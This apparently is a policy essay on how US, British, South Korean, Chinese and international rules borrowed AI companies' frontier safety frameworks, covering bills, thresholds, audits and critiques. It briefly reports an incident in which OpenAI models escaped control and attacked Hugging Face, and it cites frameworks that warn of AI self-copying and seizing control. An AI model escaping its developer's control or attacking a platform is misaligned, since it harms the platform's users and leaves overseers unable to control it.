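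The companies should therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But they must hire these auditors before the minimum standards exist, so the first auditors may have to start from each company's own procedures. A company that missed the deadline would break a promise to the president but would not violate a statute.

The administration may still influence releases. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies already need something close to permission, without a statute that sets out what they must show or gives them a way to appeal.

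### Independent verification bodies

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills use a third approach to deciding who writes the rules, which Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 as "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to choose one. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so this idea also came partly from inside the industry.

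Its supporters argue that private bodies can update technical methods faster than a legislature can. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, praised the July FRONTIER Act on these grounds in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. California's legislature passed a bill on independent verification bodies in August 2026.

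Competition can also work against safety, because a developer choosing between two verifiers that the government accepts equally has a reason to hire the cheaper and less demanding one. The scheme therefore depends on the government being willing to withdraw the licence of a verifier that approves unsafe models. Officials need enough expertise to recognise a bad approval, so private verification reduces the government's need for technical staff but can't remove it.

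### The bill that Anthropic drafted

Anthropic's draft federal bill is the most direct known case of a developer writing a proposed AI law. The company had been circulating the confidential text in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The figures come from California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose, but the draft uses them to limit when the government may act.

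The procedure would also be demanding. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model in use.

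The Hugging Face attack suggests how narrow the test is. OpenAI's models had escaped control and carried out a cyberattack, but to block them the department would have had to show that a far larger disaster was imminent.

Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and practices and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The draft thus adopted private verification without the licence that is supposed to keep evaluators honest. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest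 price.

The draft would also have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though not laws on child safety or civil rights. The July FRONTIER Act did much the same. Anthropic's version went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a model would probably be harder than under existing law.

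Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other objections, but he did not promise to change the evaluators' self-certification or the court procedure.

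Anthropic had asked for much less in 2025. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to write transparency rules instead of freezing state regulation for ten years, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. The company's proposal the following month would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, and made it illegal to lie about compliance. The 2026 draft adds outside evaluators and a way to stop a model's release. Critics called it weak because they compared it with the FRONTIER Act, and because the summer's incidents had made stricter rules politically possible.

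The two positions on state law are compatible if Amodei was objecting in 2025 to a freeze with no federal rules in its place. Still, the draft would have replaced state laws, which New York's regulator and future legislatures can strengthen, with a federal law that only Congress could strengthen. So far, Anthropic has had less success drafting legislation directly than publishing a policy that others chose to copy. None of the three bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

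### A proposed limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

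To calculate perplexity, a tester looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

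Perplexity has some of the advantages of a compute threshold. It is a single number, and developers can use scaling laws to estimate it before training. It is also closer to what the model has learned, so it would reflect improvements in training methods that a count of operations does not.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In the example above, suppose the limit is 4, and further training makes the model a better hacker but lowers its first probability from 1/2 to 1/4. The perplexity rises to about 5, so the model appears to be further from the limit even though it is more dangerous. Reinforcement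 learning can have this effect because it rewards success at tasks rather than accurate prediction.

Kaplan's objection is a strong argument against using perplexity as the only measure, but a much weaker one against agreed limits. A regulator could combine perplexity with tests of particular abilities, though it would then face the familiar problems of capability thresholds.

No bill before Congress sets a limit based on perplexity, but the SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Unlike OpenAI's limits, which depend on the level a model has reached,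 these bounds concern the speed of progress. If CAISI lets each company specify its own bound, the strictest of the federal bills will share the central feature of SB 53.

The SAFE draft came out two days after OpenAI's proposal, so the idea probably didn't come from there. Staff at AI companies had already raised the subject in July in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with more than 1,300 signatories, including chief executives. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, "responds directly" to that statement. It would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors, but the signatories had also asked for the means to control the pace.

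## Adoption in Britain, South Korea, China and international agreements

Outside the United States and the EU, company safety concepts have spread mostly through voluntary documents. Britain adopted them in October 2023, almost two years before SB 53, but still has no law on frontier AI. South Korea has made some of them mandatory. China's binding rules deal mainly with other matters, but its voluntary frameworks now contain thresholds and levels much like those of American companies.

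### Britain

Britain limited the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to frontier AI. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) argued that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with other risks. Ministers took the word "frontier" from companies and researchers but chose their own definition, the "match or exceed" test recorded in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a government study by Technology & Science Insights and Foresight.

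On 27 October, days before the summit, the government also adopted a type of company document, along with its if-then rule and, with little change, its name. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended nine practices to developers, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", a version of the companies' rule. The UK government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, called this a new framework that several companies were "already putting into action". Anthropic had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy 38 days earlier.

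The government had asked several leading companies to describe their policies in the same nine areas, and they published their answers that day. Companies and government influenced each other, since companies had supplied the main idea and the government gave them a common outline for their answers. But the UK government offered the practices only as "a potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations", and a company could ignore them without breaking any rule.

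The UK government (2023) had a panel of outside experts review its discussion paper on frontier risks, which covered social harms as well as misuse and loss of control. The panel included Paul Christiano, whose ideas Anthropic had drawn on for its policy, but also Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid, who later published criticisms of safety work that focuses on the model. Britain's narrow focus is therefore hard to attribute to a lack of advice from outside the companies, although reviewing the paper gave the panel no say over policy.

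Britain departed from company practice mainly by having public employees test the models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* assigned the new body to examine and test new types of AI, whereas SB 53 leaves testing to developers. But the institute has no legal right to see a model. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let it test models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them hadn't done so by late April 2024.

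In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary told Parliament that the institute's work did not focus on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other programmes dealt with. A month later, the drafters of the EU's Code removed discrimination from their compulsory list. They gave a legal reason, but no statute required Britain to narrow its institute's work. The similar outcome suggests that officials on both sides shared a view of which dangers belonged with frontier models, whatever the legal arguments.

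### Whether Britain has a frontier AI law

By early December 2026 Britain had no frontier AI act, and the government had not introduced a bill for one. The Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, notes that the only related powers ministers had gained were in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. These powers mainly concern illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used them by October.

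Ministers have given different reasons for the delay. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer, replied that this overstated the law, since copyright owners normally have to sue and training on licensed material is lawful. Narayan's argument also does not address Britain's main problem, which is models that foreign companies train elsewhere and sell to British customers.

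The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a better reason on 6 December. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), he feared that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

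Some evidence supports this fear. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier law, so the AI Act could account for at most the difference of four percentage points, and other European laws may explain part of that.

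The government has also been seeking powers over developers through an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it proposed in October. On Smith's reading, if an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever in the world it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the government is considering how to use the same regime for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses.

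This approach draws little from company safety concepts. Whether it covers a model would depend on who relies on the model, rather than on how much computation was used to train it or which capability threshold it had passed. It could therefore cover a mediocre model that runs part of the electricity grid but miss a much more dangerous one that no essential service uses.

The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want a broader law. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, the first of which is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. California's SB 53 would fill some of the gaps, such as those on incident reporting and whistleblowers, but not the first, because it lets each developer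 choose its own thresholds. The committee also wants a power to halt releases, which SB 53 would not provide.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The commitments had three main parts:

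- Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.
- It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became "intolerable" unless it took adequate measures.
- It would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

METR's *Common Elements* records that three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies. The other 13 promised to write the kind of document these three had invented. The Seoul commitments thus turned the practice of three competitors into an international expectation, and they included the strictest element of Anthropic's first policy, the promise to stop.

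The Seoul text sets a stricter standard than most of the frameworks that followed. Companies can define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. A threshold that depends on whether a model "significantly helps" an attacker barely meets that condition. A year later, the Code's requirement for measurable tiers was closer to the Seoul text than to the companies' own policies.

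Four more companies joined later, for a total of 20. The deadline seems to have had some effect, because Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in the eleven days before the French summit ended, though xAI's was only a draft. When Stelling and colleagues scored the signatories' frameworks in 2025, they had twelve to assess from the 20 companies that had promised one. The frameworks' low scores show that a company could keep its promise to publish one without committing to much else.

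Nobody can enforce the commitments, and the promise to stop has proved easy to qualify. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, although the text it had already signed at Seoul made no exception for cases where a competitor doesn't stop. Anthropic could reply that it still won't release a model whose risk it considers intolerable, but it also decides what is intolerable, so outsiders have little basis for contradicting it.

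### Shared thresholds and the G7 questionnaire

At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, also planned to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the French summit, according to Freshfields. Company frameworks lacked limits chosen by anyone other than the developer, and these thresholds would have supplied them. The Paris summit ended without any. Its hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to jobs, the environment and public services, and Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final declaration. India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. The company commitments made at Seoul survived this change of agenda better than the governments' plan, because each company could write its own framework without anyone else's agreement.

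The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, chose a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow its Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, began collecting responses in February 2025. The form's seven parts include risk evaluation, security and governance, as well as labelling AI-generated content and work on global problems. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

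The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't grade them. Companies describe on the form what they do about a risk but don't have to set a threshold, so the OECD has adopted public reporting but not the if-then rule. This makes it easy for a telecoms company or a small software firm to take part, but makes the answers less useful for comparing how two frontier developers would handle a dangerous model.

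### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials called the act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 had been in force for three weeks.

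The act's safety duties apply to what the decree's English summaries call "high-performance" AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 operations of cumulative training computation. South Korea borrowed this number but didn't adopt the usual term, "frontier", as its legal category.

The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the threshold as a speed of 10^26 operations per second rather than a total of 10^26 operations. A data centre that performs 10^20 operations per second would reach that total in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Reaching that speed would take a million such data centres, so no company would meet the threshold.

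Exceeding the compute threshold may not be enough to bring a system under South Korea's law. Baker Botts notes that a draft of the detailed rules combined the threshold with risk-based criteria. If a system must meet both, South Korea has avoided one weakness of SB 53, which covers large models even if they are harmless. However, developers then cannot be sure from compute alone whether the law applies.

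A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare to respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the government. These duties resemble the contents of a company safety framework, but the act doesn't require the company to publish one or to set capability thresholds. The public therefore learns less than in California, although the ministry receives results that California's government would receive only in summary. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

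The act's other main category, "high-impact" AI, has a different origin. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, describes it as AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in areas such as recruitment and loan screening. The IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the law in the tradition of the EU AI Act and Colorado's law on high-risk AI, which regulate what people use a system for. A company that offers high-impact AI must have a plan to protect users, let people supervise and intervene, and document what it has done. It must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

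South Korean law bases some duties on the computation used to train a model and others on how the model is used. Suppose a bank in Seoul screens loans with a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer may owe the safety duties for high-performance AI, and the bank owes the high-impact duties because of how it uses the model. If the bank switches to a model that took 10^24 operations, the safety duties no longer apply, but the bank still owes the high-impact duties. South Korea thus has part of what critics of model-based regulation ask for, but its list of uses is no more likely than Europe's to cover an unusual one, such as an agent that attacks a software platform during a test.

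*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, calls the compute threshold a "blunt" obligation and argues for oversight based on performance rather than reports about process. The criticism of the threshold is fair, but the alternative assumes that a regulator can measure safe performance. A regulator can do this for loan decisions by comparing error rates, but there is no agreed measure for help with biological weapons or loss of control, which is why the companies and both main laws relied on process.

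### Binding and voluntary rules in China

China regulated generative AI early, but with different dangers in mind. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets exact thresholds for these assessments. In one test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and in another it may refuse no more than 5% of acceptable ones. These figures are more precise than the American companies' thresholds for weapons, but they in large part measure whether the model avoids content that the state prohibits.

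The texts that resemble American safety frameworks are voluntary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that has not rushed to add binding law and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates to a national framework.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and research frontier risks. Most of these promises have parallels in the Seoul commitments of seven months earlier. The Chinese text borrows general practices but omits the if-then rule central to Seoul, since it requires no thresholds and contains no promise to withhold a dangerous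 model.

TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the framework's core as a list of risks, each with technical countermeasures, and see growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory as calling the new emphasis on keeping AI under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

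That probably exaggerates the change. The first version, from September 2024, already warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people. The second version added a principle of preventing loss of control and a scheme of five risk levels, from low to extremely severe. The level depends on how capable the AI is, where people use it and how widely.

The closest Chinese counterpart to an American company's policy is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, released in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks:

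| | American company policies | Shanghai framework | National framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | One or two capability thresholds for each danger | Green, yellow and red zones | Five levels of risk |
| Basis | Mostly what the model can do | The model's ability, the source of the threat and the deployment environment | Use, scale and ability |
| Early warning | Tests that precede a threshold | Yellow line | None specific to a model |
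| At the top level | Stronger safeguards; sometimes a pause | Suspend development, deployment or both | Recommended countermeasures |
| Manipulation | OpenAI dropped it; Google DeepMind added it | Included | Included more broadly, as a danger to public opinion |

The Shanghai framework deals more directly with deployment than the American policies do. The same model could be in the green zone inside a closed laboratory and in the yellow zone with internet access. The framework is also stricter on paper, because its red zone calls for suspension with no exception based on what competitors do.

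The laboratory tested recent American and Chinese models against its own framework in 2025 and placed none in the red zone. It put most in the yellow zone for persuasion and could not rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks. None reached the yellow line for cyber offence, but that finding was out of date a year later, when OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating. A laboratory that applies its own framework has the same discretion as OpenAI or Anthropic, and no Chinese law requires developers to use these lines.

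### Copying, common sources and compatibility

The texts borrowed different things and changed them in different ways:

| Text | Binding | What it borrowed | Main local change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's *Emerging processes* | No | Word, document type and content | A public institute tests models |
| Seoul commitments | No | Word, document type and content | Thresholds that others can check |
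| G7 questionnaire | No | Document type, loosely | No thresholds; wider list of subjects |
| South Korea's act and decree | Yes | Number and some content | Results go to the ministry; separate duties for high-impact uses |
| China's 2024 commitments | No | Some content | No thresholds and no promise to stop |
| China's national framework 2.0 | No | Some content | Social stability; open-source abuse |
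| Shanghai framework | No | Document type and content | Deployment built into the thresholds |

Copying best explains the British and Seoul texts, because the British government acknowledged that companies were already doing what it recommended. The framework Naver wrote after Seoul also suggests copying. It calls for an assessment every three months, or sooner if a model's performance has grown sixfold, much like the three-month and fourfold triggers in Anthropic's first policy. Combining a fixed interval with a growth multiple is unusual enough to suggest that Naver adapted Anthropic's rule, although two companies could choose a quarterly test independently.

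The dangers listed in Chinese documents are at least as likely to come from shared international sources as from company policies. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* describes an international scientific report meant to give policymakers a shared understanding of frontier risks. Chinese experts contributed to that report. Chinese and Western scientists had also proposed red lines on self-copying, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Some Chinese wording has a local source. The national framework groups nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with missiles, as China's export controls do, whereas American companies don't list missiles.

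The wish to be compatible with other countries best explains South Korea's threshold of 10^26. The government issued a draft decree on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so it more likely took the figure from President Biden's order or the bill then before California's legislature than from the finished law. It could have used the EU's lower figure, as it followed the EU on high-impact uses. Under the American figure, nearly every developer that South Korea covers already has duties in California, and also in Europe if it sells there. The higher threshold also exempts Korean companies with smaller models, which suits an act meant to promote the industry as well as regulate it.

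Compatibility also matters in China, though the aim there seems to be influence more than trade. TC260 presents its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a way to promote consensus among governments, companies and international organisations. The committee supplied its own English version, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the second version is also bilingual. Because TC260 was writing partly for foreign readers, it had reason to use terms familiar to them, so the framework's similarity to American policies is weak evidence of what Chinese developers do.

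The borrowed concept is most strained by open-source models, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their weights. American policies prescribe filters, identity checks and monitoring for models above a threshold. These safeguards work while a company runs the model on its own computers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. Developers of such models therefore have to use the threshold to decide whether to release the weights at all, since they can't add safeguards to copies that others already hold. The British MPs also list stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among their ten gaps, and warn that Chinese open-weight models could become widely embedded in the British economy.

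## Efficient borrowing or inherited blind spots

Governments saved years of work by adopting the developers' concepts, but it is less clear whether they also adopted the developers' mistakes. The arguments on each side have several steps, and an argument may be right on some of them and wrong on others.

### The case for borrowing

1. Developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models.
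2. The technology changes faster than lawmakers can revise detailed rules.
3. The state can check a published promise and enforce it.
4. Lawmakers can tighten a first law later.

If all this is true, lawmakers should start by making the developers' own practices compulsory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes roughly this argument under the motto "trust but verify". It uses cases from consumer products and energy to argue for building on industry expertise, as long as independent parties can verify the companies' claims. SB 53 adopted more of the report's trust in companies than of its call for independent verification.

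*From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and four colleagues, gives a fuller version. It proposes starting with a broad principle, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and letting each developer decide how to meet it. Regulators would watch closely, perhaps with staff permanently in the developers' offices, and would urgently build their own expertise. As they learned which practices worked, they would replace parts of the principle with specific rules.

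California's SB 53 departs from the proposal by giving developers the freedom without the principle, so they have no state-set goal to meet. The AI Act, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks, is much closer to the proposal. The argument for starting with principles therefore supports Europe's approach better than California's, although defenders of SB 53 often use it.

Developers may know their models best without knowing how to manage the risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an Oxford comparison which found that company frameworks generally don't refer to the wider literature on risk management. Developers also have reasons to play down bad news, and Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that the companies' incentives conflict with the public interest. They reply that judging a safety practice is much easier than inventing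 one. A regulator that couldn't design a filter against weapons requests could still hire biologists to try to get past one. This is a good reply where a regulator has the job of judging safety practices, but SB 53 doesn't give anyone that job.

The technology changes too fast for a law to prescribe specific safety methods. Suppose a 2023 law had required developers to teach models to refuse harmful requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. By 2024, Schuett and colleagues note, research suggested that changing the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better, but developers would have had to keep using the older method.

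The objection is that fast change justifies leaving methods open, but not aims. A legislature can define how many deaths make a catastrophe without revising the number every year. American nuclear regulation also began with concrete rules, written by the government's own experts, and moved towards principles later. Schuett and colleagues discuss this case and reply that starting with rules makes sense when adequate safety measures already exist, when people outside the companies can improve them equally well, and when legal certainty is a priority. They didn't think frontier AI met these conditions. Their reply is convincing for filters and training methods, but it doesn't explain why a state should also let companies set the acceptable level of risk.

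The state can check whether a company keeps a promise, but *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Checking can also be expensive. Albergotti's *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for. Three such investigations would cost more than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

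However, checking a promise is usually simpler than reconstructing an attack. An auditor can find out fairly cheaply whether a company ran a test on time or kept its logs. California is now trying to create a supply of such auditors. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as covering verification organisations and a state registry. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) adds that the registry must exist by 1 January 2029, after which only registered people may carry out the audits it covers.

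The California provisions that Xinhua describes concern who may audit a company. They don't require developers to have audits, although CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that the new laws do. The provisions make any future audit requirement easier to carry out.

**Lawmakers can tighten the law later.** For example, the audit laws came less than a year after SB 53. Company positions can change too. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but it supported both audit laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the audit laws because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

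The objection comes partly from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* itself, which warns that early choices can create "enduring path dependencies". In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues expect California's first decisions on implementation to shape how the state manages risks for years. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) goes further and opposes most new technology laws, on the grounds that legislators turn temporary guesses into rules that are hard to undo. Dickinson would rely instead on general laws against fraud and negligence, which courts can apply to any technology. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack shows that older laws can apply to new conduct, but the state could sue only after the attack.

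California has so far tightened its rules by adding to them. Taking away a power companies already have, such as choosing their own capability thresholds, would be a harder test of whether a first law can be corrected.

### The case against borrowing

1. Whoever defines a risk also defines the duty to reduce it.
2. Companies tend to leave out the risks that would be expensive for them to address.
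3. Early legal terms are hard to replace.
4. Rules modelled on the leading companies' practices may protect those companies from competition.

A law built on company concepts would then be narrower than it looks, harder to correct, or unfair to rivals.

**How a risk is defined determines the legal duty.** *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that companies can use technology to reduce the burden the law places on them. Some technologies help a company avoid an existing law. For example, a company that encrypts personal data may be able to argue that privacy rules no longer apply. Other technologies help companies influence future laws. Yew and Judge put safety testing in this group and compare it to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

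Their main evidence is that companies present tests in their frameworks as rigorous enough to guide decisions about dangerous models, but call the science of testing "nascent" when they write to governments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in a 2024 letter about SB 1047. A company can use the first claim to gain trust in its own policy and the second to resist outside rules. Government institutes and company-funded academic grants add to the tests' authority. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a related complaint, that most work on AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry.

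Both claims about testing could be true, though, because a test may be good enough to justify caution but too unreliable to write into a statute. Yew and Judge describe company commitments as a way to head off binding rules, but in September 2025, the month their paper came out, California gave legal force to commitments of this kind. A narrower version of their argument still holds, because the companies' commitments influenced what kind of law California passed, and the companies still write the commitments. Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety techniques are useless or that companies are insincere about them.

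*AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) looks for a similar effect in the wording of the AI Act. In the April 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people. The essay argues that by December 2023 the emphasis had moved towards the safety of the AI. But the final Act still names health, safety and fundamental rights among its aims. ChatGPT also came out between the two texts, which gave legislators their own reason to regulate general-purpose models.

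**The policies seem to concentrate on dangers that companies can address without much disruption to sales, and to leave out others.** Few paying customers want instructions for a nerve agent, so a company loses little by blocking them, but reducing bias in job screening could affect a product that thousands of employers use. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance, when it published its first policy, that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude".

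One objection to the commercial explanation is that the same policy promised to pause training, which could have been extremely expensive. Companies also test for cyberattack skills that come with the programming ability they sell. Critics can reply that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it became expensive and that OpenAI added an exception for competitors. The commercial explanation is therefore better at predicting which promises last than which ones companies make.

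**Early terms are hard to replace.** CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws of California, New York and Illinois as signs of agreement on published safety frameworks. Each new law gives the next legislature another reason to use the same terms. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks one of these terms, "the model", is already going out of date. Developers change a model's weights almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously. Many thresholds also missed early "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced but got their skill from extra reinforcement learning.

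Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, would regulate the company instead, including its research practices and all its models. Lawmakers can clearly make such a change, since SB 53 already uses revenue to decide who has the heavier duties, and the federal FRONTIER Act would use a company's AI spending. But both tests still rely on a definition of the frontier model, so lawmakers have so far added a better term without replacing the old one.

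**The rules may protect the leading companies.** This complaint comes mostly from people who want less regulation. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, defines regulatory capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, and argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for it. The article warns of the harms that captured rules could cause and criticises several proposed remedies. Showing that capture has happened would require evidence from particular laws.

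In one scenario Dickinson describes, a leading company presents its own procedures as "best practices", knowing that rivals with less money or a different kind of product will struggle to copy them. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 1%, a share 40 times as large.

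R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI regulation. When American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds and bootleggers gained customers from it. In R Street's comparison, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and any companies that profit from stricter rules would be the bootleggers.

Open models raise a similar concern, because rules written around filters and user bans suit companies that keep their weights private. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) instead recommends regulating high-risk applications and requiring disclosure while keeping development open, because more people could help find and counter threats. Disclosure duties fit open and closed models about equally well. But for the rare model so dangerous that nobody should have its weights, regulating applications wouldn't be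 enough, because it wouldn't stop someone already willing to break the law.

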